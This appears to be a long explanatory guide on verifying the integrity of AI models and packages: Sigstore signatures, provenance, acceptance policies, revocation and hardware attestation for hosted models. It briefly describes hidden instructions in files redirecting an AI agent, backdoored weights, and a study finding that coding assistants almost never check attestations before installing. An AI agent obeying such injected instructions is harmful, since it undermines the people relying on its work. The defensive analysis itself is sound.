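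These results make the rebuild alarm in the TanStack table less reliable. About a quarter of the finished rebuilds of npm packages with provenance did not match the originals, and almost all of these packages were presumably not malicious. An unexplained extra file in the original could be malware or the output of a build step. A mismatch is a much stronger warning when earlier versions of the same package have matched, so rebuilders should publish their results for every version.

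Google's OSS Rebuild service rebuilds popular packages and publishes its own attestations. Solarin and colleagues compared it with their program on 600 widely used packages. Their program matched 331 packages and OSS Rebuild matched 158, while neither matched 39%. The comparison probably understates what OSS Rebuild can do, because the service did not yet support half the packages, and Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed features that need extra configuration.

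Rebuilders are likely to help least with the libraries that run models. On PyPI, rebuilt packages with compiled code matched the published versions far less often than pure Python ones, because compiled output depends on the compiler and its settings. Much AI software, including PyTorch, relies on compiled code for speed. Solarin and colleagues did not study AI packages separately, so the vendor has no measured match rate for its own libraries. It could build the few most important ones from source itself and sign the results.

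### The registry's own signature

A build can also install a package from the wrong registry, which is called dependency confusion. Suppose the vendor keeps private packages on its own registry and downloads the rest from npm. If an attacker publishes an npm package with the same name as a private one and a higher version number, a badly configured build may install the attacker's copy. The vendor can detect this by checking the package's provenance if it knows which source repository to expect, but few packages have provenance.

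A signature from the registry would show where the package came from. McCann notes that Hex.pm, the registry for Erlang and Elixir, signs its packages, and that NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, can add its own signature after the publisher's, although installation doesn't require it by default. Go uses a public log of package digests, which exposes a changed copy of an existing version but doesn't show which registry served it. Notary lets publishers sign container images and recipients verify them at download.

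McCann proposes that every registry hold a signing key and countersign each package it accepts. The vendor would record in advance which registry is responsible for which names, along with a fingerprint of that registry's key, and the vendor's installer would refuse packages signed by any other registry. This fits the production rule because the registry signs only for its own acts of accepting and distributing the file.

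The proposal assumes that attackers have not broken into the vendor's registry or stolen signing keys. It would not have stopped the TanStack attack, in which npm was the right registry and the upload used the project's real identity. Its practical value to the vendor is in protecting the names of private packages.

### Records of code written by AI agents

Source attestations record which account made a change, but not whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. *Agentic process evidence* cites a statement by Google's chief executive that, as of April 2026, AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. The author's name on a change is poor evidence of who wrote it, because anyone can enter a false one. The Hacker News reported that the malware in the May attack stored some stolen data in repositories under an author address beginning "claude@", a name that suggests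 Anthropic's AI model.

*Agentic process evidence*, by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes a signed record for each commit (a saved change to the source code). The record identifies the AI model, the program that ran it and the person accountable for the change, and it contains digests of the logs from each session that contributed to the commit. It can also list the tools the agent used, so that if a tool later turns out to be compromised, the organisation can search for the changes made with it. A check before merging or release would block any commit whose record is missing or invalid.

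The system that runs the agent signs the record, so the logs and signing key must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could alter its own record. Even then, a valid signature can't prove that the system captured every session. The format requires an accountable owner but makes human reviewers optional, so an organisation that wants evidence of human review has to require that field itself. The paper, from October 2026, describes the components but doesn't report them in operation. A separate draft format called Agent Trace records authorship line by line, which would help when a person and an agent worked on the same file.

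SLSA's Source Track limits what an AI agent can approve, because the two trusted people at Level 4 must be human. But an organisation may give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, for example so that a dependency updater can merge its changes without the usual review. SLSA requires that nobody can alter such a robot's identity or code on their own. Hidden instructions in a file that an AI agent reads can change its behaviour without changing its code, so an agent could meet the definition of a trusted robot and still be open to manipulation. A buyer offered a Source Level 4 claim should ask which robots have exceptions and whether any of them are AI agents.

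## Checking attestations on receipt

Attestations protect the hospital's software vendor only if the vendor checks them, and a careless check can let a bad file through. The receiver's procedure has seven steps:

1. Learn from a trusted source which identity should have signed the files.
2. Verify the signature and its entry in the transparency log.
3. Recompute the digests of the files that the application will load.
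4. Compare the signed claims with the acceptance policy.
5. Investigate any attestation that is missing or weaker than last time.
6. Record the result.
7. Repeat the procedure for every update.

### Whose signature to expect

Accepting any valid signature is a serious mistake, because anyone with an email account can sign a file through Sigstore and receive a genuine certificate and log entry. An attacker who swaps a model can therefore sign the replacement, and a program that checks only the signature will report success. The certificate contains the wrong name, but the program doesn't compare it with the expected signer's.

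To check a keyless signature, the receiver needs to know which identity to expect and which login service is behind it. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* includes both in its standard command for cosign, the program that checks container images. Cosign refuses to run a keyless check without an expected identity, according to a GitHub bug report from a user who had followed documentation that left it out. Users can still get around this rule with a very broad pattern. Chainguard, which supplies container images, names one exact workflow in its instructions for checking public images on isolated networks, but its pattern for private images accepts every identity from one login service.

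SLSA describes three ways for a receiver to learn the expected values. The receiver can accept the first version as it is and compare later ones with it, the producer can publish the values, or the package's name can be tied permanently to one source repository. IBM publishes its values for Granite, but its page spells the signing address in lower case in the text and with capitals in the command. A case-sensitive comparison against the wrong spelling could reject genuine files.

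The published values that a receiver checks a signature against can also be wrong. The blog Mendhak describes a failed check of a Python release. The log entry showed that the signer had logged in through GitHub, while Python's documentation named Google. The blogger reported the error and the maintainers corrected the page, but the check still failed with the right service, so there was also another fault. Reporting the mismatch was the right response, because a receiver who copies the expected identity from the signature will always get a match, even on an attacker's file.

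The expected identity should also come from a different source than the files. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from NGC, which also supplies the model and the signature, so an attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three. The vendor can reduce this risk by keeping its first copy of the certificate and asking NVIDIA through another channel if the certificate changes.

### The signature, the log and the files

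Red Hat says a keyless check of a model covers the certificate from Fulcio, the signer's identity, the record in Rekor and the signature over the manifest. The program reports an error if any of these checks fails, so the danger is that somebody turns one off. Chainguard's instructions for isolated networks use an option whose name begins with "insecure" to skip the log check. The receiver still learns who signed the image, but a thief with a stolen login no longer has to leave a public trace. If the bundle contains proof of the log entry, checking that proof offline is better than skipping the log.

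The vendor should recompute the digests on the copy that the application will load, not on the download folder. It should also choose carefully which paths the check ignores. IBM's command skips two items that belong to Git, and each further exception gives an attacker another place to put a file.

According to Arif and colleagues, developers on open model hubs rarely sign a whole release, and receivers rarely verify one, because people there treat templates and settings as files they can freely edit.

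A faulty checker is harder to spot. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) notes that the in-toto statement format does not require a verifier to check every subject, so a program could match one file out of thirty and report success. The vendor can test the checker on three altered copies, one with a single byte changed in one file, one with an extra file, and one signed under another identity. The checker should reject all three.

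*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes arranging the digests in a tree so that receivers who frequently check large models need to recheck only the parts that changed.

### Claims, and evidence that gets weaker

For packages, SLSA recommends that the receiver keep a list of trusted builders and the highest Build Level it trusts each one to meet. In SLSA's example, a builder claims Level 3 but the receiver trusts it only to Level 2. The receiver then compares the source repository and build settings with the expected values, and should reject any setting it does not recognise. These comparisons catch an attacker who uses a trusted platform to build from an unofficial copy of the project. They would not have caught the TanStack attack, where the repository and workflow were the expected ones. They also don't help if a developer types the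 wrong package name, because an attacker's similarly named package can have accurate provenance.

A receiver who checks only the attestations that arrive won't notice a missing one. For example, a package version that an attacker publishes with a stolen password may have no provenance. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has had an optional rule that refuses a version if any version published earlier had stronger evidence.

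*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the rule on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 failures among the popular packages came from a single release, version 6.3.1 of semver. Its maintainers had fixed a vulnerability in the current version, which had provenance, and then published the same fix for an older version by hand, without provenance, so the rule blocked a security fix as a possible attack.

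Santos-Grueiro also tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 past incidents involving stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17, all from the five incidents where earlier versions had provenance or similar evidence. The test had to assume that the malicious releases had no evidence, because the registries no longer serve those releases. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, since pnpm checks only whether evidence exists, not whose it is.

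Waiting would have worked better in these cases. Refusing every release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. The rule is still useful for attacks that go unnoticed for longer, provided earlier versions had evidence.

#### How many alarms to expect

Packages seldom lose their provenance. In release histories covering about two and a half years, Santos-Grueiro followed 188 packages whose stable releases had at some point carried provenance or a similar attestation, and 19 of them (10.1%) later published a stable release without it. If 200 of the vendor's packages have had provenance and they lose it at the same rate, the vendor can expect about eight such cases a year, which is few enough to investigate each one.

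Strict identity rules raise far more alarms. Among 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, a rule that the signer's full identity must never change raised an alert on 125 (75.8%). Most of these alerts are probably harmless. The certificate names the branch or version tag, so a project that signs from tags gets a new identity with each release. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the figure to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking branch names only for projects that sign from separate maintenance branches.

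None of the 41 malicious releases had a keyless signature, so identity rules that compare keyless signers flagged none of them. The vendor therefore needs a rule for missing evidence as well as one for identity.

A missing attestation doesn't always mean an attack. In April 2026, the maintainers of uuid fixed a vulnerability in three older versions. They published one fix by hand, without an attestation, and the other two through their normal process. Five days later, they republished the first fix through the normal process. A vendor that had asked about the missing attestation could have installed the republished version.

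Any exception the vendor accepts should name the exact version. The maintainers of axios, another JavaScript package, published version 0.30.3 by hand, and an attacker later published 0.30.4. Both releases came from the same account and lacked provenance, so a vendor that exempted the whole package would have accepted the attacker's version.

### A short acceptance policy

The policy below is for the hospital's software vendor. It assumes the vendor no longer uses the volunteer's files and instead gets the fine-tuned weights from the specialist firm and quantizes them itself.

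1. Signer: the signature must come from the release workflow in the firm's model repository, with GitHub as the login service. Any version tag is acceptable, but an employee's personal signature is not.
2. Files: the signed manifest must list every file in the folder, and every digest must match.
3. Formats: the weights must be in safetensors format. The vendor refuses pickle files and program code.
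4. Claims: the firm must supply signed claims that identify the laboratory's original weights and the clinical notes by digest, and a clinical test result that names the root digest of this delivery.
5. Versions: the vendor refuses any version older than the one in use, unless its head of engineering approves.
6. Outcomes: a wrong signer, a failed signature, a mismatched digest or a forbidden format blocks the delivery. A missing or weaker claim sends it to quarantine, a separate store that production systems cannot read, until a named person resolves the problem.
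7. Records: the vendor keeps the result, the digests, the attestations and the policy version for as long as the hospital keeps summaries produced with the model.

The vendor gets the expected identity from its contract with the firm. Suppose the firm then makes three deliveries:

| Check | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and log entry | Valid | Valid | Valid |
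| Signer | Release workflow | An engineer's personal email address | Release workflow |
| Manifest and digests | Match | Match | Match |
| Format of the weights | safetensors | safetensors | pickle |
| Claims | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Result | Accept | Block | Block |

Version 3.1 goes on to the vendor's own tests, since the policy doesn't cover how well the model summarizes patient records.

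Version 3.2 would pass any check that accepted all valid signatures. The vendor should call the firm on the number in the contract, not one that came with the delivery. The engineer may have signed by hand because the workflow was broken, in which case the firm can fix it and release the model again. If nobody at the firm recognises the signature, the vendor has probably found an attack, and the log entry shows the time and the address used.

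The signature on version 3.3 shows that the pickle file came from the firm, which may have changed how its training program saves weights. But a pickle file can run code when opened, whoever signed it. The vendor should ask the firm to export the weights again as safetensors. It shouldn't convert the file on an ordinary machine, because the conversion program would have to open it. The new release will have a new root digest, so the firm also needs to issue a new test result.

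### Relying on someone else's check

The hospital never holds the weights, so it cannot run these checks itself. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines an attestation for this situation. A verifier checks an artifact against a policy and signs a statement that gives the artifact's digest, the policy, the time and the result (passed or failed). The receiver then needs to check only this summary.

The summary also lets a supplier keep details confidential, such as a subcontractor's name. The format is mainly for reporting SLSA levels, but it accepts custom values, so the vendor could report a pass under its own model policy. Some tools already produce these summaries. Oracle's open-source Macaron does, according to Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, and so does a commercial product described in Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate*.

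Anyone can sign a summary that reports a pass, so the hospital could repeat the mistake of accepting any valid signature. SLSA requires receivers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. For example, Google can sign for its own deployment service, but GitHub cannot sign for Google's. The hospital can rely on a summary if:

- it named the verifier in advance and knows which identity signs for it;
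- it has read the policy, and the summary includes the policy's digest;
- the digest in the summary matches the files now running;
- the check is recent enough, since the format records a time but has no expiry date.

Even then, a vendor that checks its own product has a reason to pass it. The hospital should either name an outside verifier or reserve the right to see the underlying attestations and check a sample of them. It should also check whether the field that counts dependencies is missing or empty. If the field is missing, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, whereas an empty field means there are none.

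A hub's check offers less. The "Signed" badge on NGC is a label on a web page and comes with no policy or signed result that the buyer could keep. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) notes that receivers who verify signatures don't have to depend on an intermediary's reputation, but a buyer who relies on the badge does.

### The promotion gate

A receiver can also run checks automatically before an artifact enters its systems. Tan and colleagues propose an "attestation-aware promotion gate" that every model, dataset or package must pass before it is used in training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans for malicious code. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor running programs, such as a warning about an unexpected attempt to connect to the internet. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact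 and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a model from a public hub that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines the model and records possible remedies, such as repackaging the files or supplying a signature. If the organisation then loads the model in an isolated environment and sees suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

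Tan and colleagues have so far only planned an evaluation. They intend to test the gate on a malicious package, harmful files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that reacted to everything would have perfect coverage, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless files matters just as much. They also plan to measure delays and how often quarantine records give staff useful instructions.

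Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that does part of this job for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. Before an application starts, the add-on verifies its model against an exact identity and login service, and blocks the application if the check fails. When Sigstore announced the add-on, it described it as an early proof of concept.

The add-on checks only applications that carry a certain label when they are created. If someone forgets the label, the application starts without a check. In Sigstore's example, the expected identity includes a version tag, so the vendor would have to update the setting for each release. This is extra work, but it stops a hub from serving an older release with a valid signature.

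### Whether anyone checks

AI coding assistants now install much of the software that developers use. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tests whether they look at attestations and similar evidence first. Shan registered the plan before running any trials, then made nine copies of each of six research software projects. One copy had nothing added. Five others each had a bill of materials, a signed release, a build attestation, a statement of official channels, or all four. Two had a signature or attestation from an identity that the project had not declared, as a hijacked release would. The last had contradictory project information.

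Three models then tried to install the copies, with and without a step that asked for approval before each command. In 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened one of the added files before installing the software or ending the session. No assistant ran a command to verify anything, even in the 384 trials with a wrong signer, where only one assistant opened the signature.

All nine positive trials came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. Shan also ran a smaller test with three more capable models (GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.6), which opened a file in one of 194 trials. The approval step made no measurable difference, but a script approved every request, so the study doesn't show what a careful person would have done.

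The assistants were asked to install software, with one fixed set of instructions for each way of operating them. The study therefore measures what they do by default, and they might do better if told to verify signatures. The test containers had no network connection, so an assistant couldn't have consulted a public log, though the command records would have shown an attempt. Six projects and nine positive trials are too few to rank the models or the types of evidence.

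Shan concludes that developers should build verification into the program that runs the assistant. The study did not test such a program, but the advice is sensible because a fixed check runs whether or not the model initiates it. The assistants may also have had little exposure to verification, since Shan's earlier check of 30 projects in the same fields found two with signed releases and one with an attestation.

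There is some evidence that developers use automatic checks when a tool offers them. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's rule, though 37.1% of them exempted some releases from it.

Others had settings that left almost no releases for the rule to check. One setting makes pnpm skip the rule for releases older than a chosen age, and another makes it refuse releases younger than a chosen age. If a developer sets both to seven days, pnpm refuses the younger releases and skips the rule for the older ones. Of the 588 repositories that used both settings, 157 had this problem, so the rule could check only packages exempt from the waiting period. Neither study measured how often people verify signatures on models.

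### When a past claim proves false

A producer can't withdraw a signature in a way that makes it stop verifying, because the mathematics gives the same answer as before. Revocation therefore means that each receiver changes its own policy and goes back over what it accepted earlier. What it should refuse depends on what went wrong:

| What proved false | What to refuse | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
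| One claim about a sound file, such as an inflated score | That claim | Whether the file still meets the policy without it |
| The claim that a file is safe | The file's digest | Everything made from the file or containing it |
| The signer's identity, because of a stolen login or key | Signatures made since the theft, or all of them if the date is unknown | Deliveries accepted under that identity |
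| Several claims, because the signer lied | The signer | Everything accepted on the signer's word |
| A verification summary | The verifier's summaries until it corrects the fault | The original attestations |

When a thief signs with a stolen login, the log records the time of each signing, so the vendor can keep releases signed before the theft and refuse later ones. A thief with a stolen long-lived key can backdate signatures if there is no log, so the vendor has to refuse everything signed with that key until the producer signs its genuine releases again with a new one.

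Taking a bad file off a registry doesn't remove copies already installed. The malicious releases in the incidents Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, long enough for automated systems to install them. Lockfiles record the exact versions that a project installs. Version 10 of pnpm applies its rule only when it selects a version anew, so a normal installation keeps a version in the lockfile even if the rule would now block it. The vendor should therefore apply its current policy to new deliveries and, whenever the policy changes, to everything already in use.

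#### Finding every affected system

Suppose the laboratory announces that its original weights, digest 7a1f, contain a backdoor. If the vendor searches its servers for that digest, it will find nothing, because it never deployed that file. It has to follow the signed claims forward instead:

1. The specialist firm's claim names 7a1f as the parent of the fine-tuned weights, 52c8.
2. The vendor's own record shows that it quantized 52c8 to produce c3d9.
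3. The bill of materials for the application shows that container 8b20 includes c3d9.
4. The cloud host's deployment records show where 8b20 is running and since when.

The vendor can then stop the application or return to an earlier model that did not come from 7a1f. It also has to tell the hospital which dates are affected, so staff can review the patient summaries produced then. For a bad package, the search starts with the bills of materials, and the vendor should also replace any passwords and keys the package could have read.

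Verification summaries need the same treatment. The format has a field for the digests of the attestations that the verifier relied on, so the hospital can search for summaries based on a false claim. The field is optional, so the hospital should require it in the contract. Without it, the hospital would have to ask the verifier to repeat every check from the affected period.

The search finds only links that somebody recorded. If the firm had left the parent's digest out of its claim, the vendor would have no link between 7a1f and its own model. The vendor should treat a model with a missing link as affected until the firm shows otherwise.

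## Models reached through a hosted service

A customer who calls a model over the internet sends a prompt and gets text back. It receives no files, so it has no digests to recompute and no signature to check. Suppose the hospital's software vendor adds a feature that needs a larger model, which the laboratory doesn't release. A cloud host runs this model, and the vendor's application sends it patient notes. The vendor has three questions, and different parties could answer them:

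| Question | Who could vouch for the answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | The laboratory, for the weights it gave the host; the host, for the weights it loaded | The vendor usually sees only a model name, which the host can set to anything |
| Has anyone altered or replaced it? | The host; the processor, if it signs a record of what it loaded | The host would be vouching for itself, and few processors are set up to do this |
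| What happened to the patient notes? | The host, in a contract; an auditor; the processor, for which software handled them | A contract says what should happen, not what did |

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dishonest provider can save money by running a cheaper, weaker model and passing off its answers as those of the expensive one. Hosts do sometimes swap models without telling anyone. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests hosting services every day, records a case from 5 May 2026 in which a program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and got Qwen3.5-122B. The program detected the swap only because it compares the model's name with the one it requested. The host may have had an innocent reason, such as retiring the older model.

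In principle, a host could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer, but Pal and colleagues note that such proofs add significant computation. Companies now sell hardware attestation instead, in which a processor signs a statement about the software it is running.

### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation depends on confidential computing. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator can't look inside. The IETF's RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, names the roles involved:

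- The attester is the machine that makes claims about itself, called evidence.
- The endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the machine's ability to measure itself and sign the result.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that an approved machine should report.
- The verifier compares the evidence with those values, applies a policy and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide what to do, such as whether to send patient notes.

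With a signed file, one party usually does the last two jobs. RATS separates them, which helps customers who can't interpret a processor's evidence themselves. A typical check has six steps:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next by computing its digest, and only then starts it. No layer can change the record about itself.
2. The protected environment creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
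3. The party checking the machine sends a nonce, a random number used once, so that the host can't replay old evidence.
4. The processor signs the measurements, the nonce and the public key, using a key that its maker built into the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and the measurements against the reference values. It also checks settings, such as whether debugging is off.
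6. The customer encrypts its prompt with the public key from the evidence.

Without the last step, the host could show the customer a well-behaved machine and send the prompts to a different one.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the GPU has to supply evidence too. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, its Blackwell GPUs contain a signing key that is fused into the chip at the factory and that software can never read.

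### Two routes for the result

RATS describes two ways for a result to reach the relying party, here the customer. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to customers, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the customer, who passes it to a verifier, as an employer checks an applicant's references.

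| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the evidence first | The verifier | The customer |
| What the customer must be able to read | The signed result | The verifier's result; the evidence itself only if the customer is also the verifier |
| Main advantage | One result can serve many customers | The customer can choose the verifier and send its own nonce |
| Main drawback | The result ages until the machine renews it | The customer needs a verifier at hand for each check |

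Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses both models for its encrypted hosting service, Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the customer runs a proxy, a small program that checks the service before sending it any data. If the service runs on AMD processors, the proxy sends a nonce and examines the CPU's evidence itself, and NVIDIA's verification service checks the GPU. If it runs on Intel processors, Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for only a few minutes, which the proxy then checks.

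For patient notes, the background-check model is the better choice if the vendor can run the verifier itself, because that leaves one fewer outside party to trust. A small firm without security staff would probably do better with the passport model and a well-known verifier.

### Who fills each role

The roles in the vendor's case would look like this:

| Role | Who fills it | What could go wrong |
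|---|---|---|
| Attester | The host's server, with its CPU and GPU | Somebody extracts the chip's key and forges evidence |
| Endorser | AMD or Intel for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU | The maker keeps vouching for a chip whose key has leaked |
| Reference value provider | The chip makers for firmware and drivers, the authors of the serving software for that software, the laboratory for the weights | One of them approves software that copies prompts |
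| Verifier | The vendor's own program, or a service such as Intel's | It passes a machine that should fail |
| Relying party | The vendor, before it sends notes; the laboratory, before it releases the weights | It accepts a failed or missing result |

The laboratory is a relying party because it doesn't want the host to copy its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting the customer's data and protecting the model as separate parts of the problem. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds the host's concern that a customer's or laboratory's software may attack its machines. The usual way to protect the weights is to deliver them encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes the attestation check.

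In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is much weaker evidence because its 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by an OPAQUE executive, adds that the release decision has to account for software updates. An update changes the measurements, so the laboratory has to approve the new version before the host can use it.

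#### When one firm fills several roles

RATS allows one organisation to hold any combination of roles, but some combinations are safer than others. NVIDIA makes the GPU, endorses it, publishes its expected measurements and runs a verification service. Combining these roles adds little risk, because a customer who distrusts NVIDIA's chips can't rely on the evidence anyway. Intel (2026) now offers a second verifier for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs, which helps if NVIDIA's service makes a mistake, but the evidence still depends on keys that NVIDIA put in the chips.

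It is riskier to let the company being examined decide what counts as a pass. If a host writes the serving software, chooses its expected measurements and displays the result as a badge on its own website, the customer learns only that the software meets the host's own standard. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a research system, built on ordinary CPUs and GPUs, that shifts trust from a single provider controlling the whole arrangement to parties that users can check independently.

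Cohere also produces the serving software, its expected measurements and the customer's proxy. As safeguards, it publishes the expected measurements in signed releases that appear in Sigstore's public log, and it says that outsiders can rebuild the software from source and compare the measurements. Intel will also supply evidence that its own verification service ran unmodified code, so a customer can check the verifier.

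### What has to be public

A measurement is only a digest, so someone has to show what software it represents. If a host publishes the expected measurement and nothing else, customers can see when the software changes but not whether it logs their prompts. To check that, they need either source code that produces the same measurement when rebuilt, or a signed statement naming the measurement from a reviewer who inspected the software. A public log of approved measurements also makes it harder for a host to prepare a special version for one customer.

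Cohere's documentation describes its code as open source, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the company still planned to open the full serving stack to independent auditors. A buyer should confirm that the published code covers everything that handles plain-text prompts, including the proxy.

The weights need the same treatment. Cohere's list of measured items covers the firmware, kernel, serving software, container policy and GPU driver, but doesn't name the model's weights. The serving software could still protect them if it contains the root digest of the approved release and loads only weights that match it. Changing the digest would then change the software's measurement. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, describe a working pipeline that combines hardware attestation for the machine with signed provenance for the files.

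If a model's weights are secret, the vendor cannot compare the digest with public weights. It can still tell whether the model changed between two dates and whether the model is the same one an outside evaluator tested.

### The cost of checking weights as they load

If the serving software checks the weights, it has to hash them every time a machine starts. Hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper from Intel Labs. Hashing on the GPU is faster and leaves an attacker little time to change the weights between the check and their use.

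Gan and Ghodsi's reported 269-fold speedup is for the SHA-3 algorithm. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, and with that algorithm the GPU was at most 30 times as fast in the main test and 52 times as fast on a data-centre A100. Their fastest method needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model they tested, and four types of GPU produced identical digests. However, the largest model was 8.6 GB, far smaller than many hosted models.

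The GPU method combines digests in a tree, so its result won't match an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file. The laboratory would have to sign digests computed the same way.

The Intel Labs paper claims that GPU hashing cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB rather than several minutes. It also claims that the GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That can only apply to data already in the GPU's memory, because 100 GB takes about three seconds to arrive at the paper's stated connection speed of 32 GB per second. A few seconds is therefore a plausible best case with fast storage. The paper's plan to have the hardware attest the check depends on Intel TDX Connect, a future feature that would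 extend the protected environment to the GPU.

Confidential computing also slows the model slightly. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, reports a best case of 98% of normal speed on Blackwell GPUs and says that smaller units of work slow down more. *OpenPcc* adds a single-digit percentage to the GPU's processing time for each request, on top of the hardware's own overhead. Its attestation adds only a few milliseconds per request if the system reuses each result for a while.

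### What a passing check leaves open

A passing check, like a valid signature on a file, doesn't show how the model behaves. NVIDIA says the protection doesn't cover flaws in the application, attacks that take the service offline, or networks and storage outside the protected environment. The machine takes its measurements mainly at startup, so fresh evidence may not reveal an attacker who broke into the running program later.

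Other systems may also handle the prompt before it reaches the protected machine. Venice, which resells access to models, has to check the customer's key, count usage for billing and route the request to a provider, which routes it again (Bednar 2026, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*). Bednar argues that the systems doing this all need attestation too. End-to-end encryption helps because it lets a router forward a prompt without being able to read it.

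The most serious weakness is in the hardware. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or someone with a stolen key made it. That person could sign evidence for a machine that doesn't exist. The host is well placed to try this because it has physical access to the machines. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier can trust only particular devices, such as those in a physically secure place, instead of every chip the maker endorses. This is practical for a vendor with its own reserved machines, but much less so for a customer of a large shared service.

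### Services that customers could check in 2026

Several companies let customers check a hosted model in 2026. The registry's findings below are from May, and the other entries are based on the companies' own descriptions.

| Service | What customers can check | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | CPU, GPU and serving software, with a certificate on every response | The documentation doesn't list the weights among the measured items |
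| io.net | The GPU machine, and a signature on each response | No independent test |
| NEAR AI | CPU, GPU and software | Its gateway accepted any up-to-date Intel confidential machine, whatever software it ran |
| Phala models sold through RedPill | CPU, GPU and software for some models | The operator could log in to the machines |
| Tinfoil | A manual audit found that the operator's settings don't affect prompts | The registry's automatic test confirmed nothing |
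| Venice | Depends on the model | Only one of four models returned evidence |

Of the 22 models the registry tested, one passed every automatic check that applied to it. This result overstates the problem, because several failures came only from timeouts or from models that the service no longer offered. The checks also don't cover who can change the software or whether it contains a back door, so passing them is not enough.

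The RedPill case shows why. The Phala models ran on a development version of the operating system that installed the operator's login key at startup. The startup script was part of the measured software, so the hardware's report was accurate even though the operator could log in to the machine. A customer who compared the measurements with the published values without reading the script would have found a match. According to the registry, switching to the production version would fix the problem.

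NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved measurements, which is the same mistake as accepting any valid signature on a file. A strict client program solved this by requiring specific measurements for each model. The registry also reports that Phala's verification program read the tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures, and that the registry's own tests inherit this flaw.

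Some services sign their answers. *Don't Trust, Verify*, from io.net, describes a customer who sends a nonce, checks the machine's report and then verifies each response against a signing key in that report. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* describes a signed receipt and a digest of each response. The vendor can store these signatures with the patient summary and later show which machine produced the text, but they don't make the machine itself more trustworthy. Sharif's draft would also have the digests of the weights and the prompt signed along with each answer.

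Phala's catalogue consists of open-weight models, so the vendor may not find the model it wants. It can instead rent confidential machines and run an open model itself. Google Cloud sells such machines and quotes a customer, Vertebrae, that needed signed evidence for both the CPU and the GPU. If the vendor moved its own quantized model onto these machines, it could set the expected measurements and check them itself. The hospital's chain would then no longer rely on the host vouching for itself.

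### When the host offers nothing to check

Hosts usually offer no hardware attestation. Kerner explains that encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a prompt sits in plain text in the machine's memory while the model processes it. Without attestation, the customer has to rely on contracts and documents, plus a few tests of its own.

The vendor can save the model name and version from every response, and reject answers from a model it didn't request. This catches open substitutions like the one at NEAR AI, but not a host that lies about the name. The vendor can also test the service each month with, for example, 400 questions drawn at random from a larger private bank. If the model usually gets 90% right, chance alone will typically move the score by about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 85% would be a clear warning. A fall to 89% would mean little, so the test could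 easily miss a switch to a slightly weaker model.

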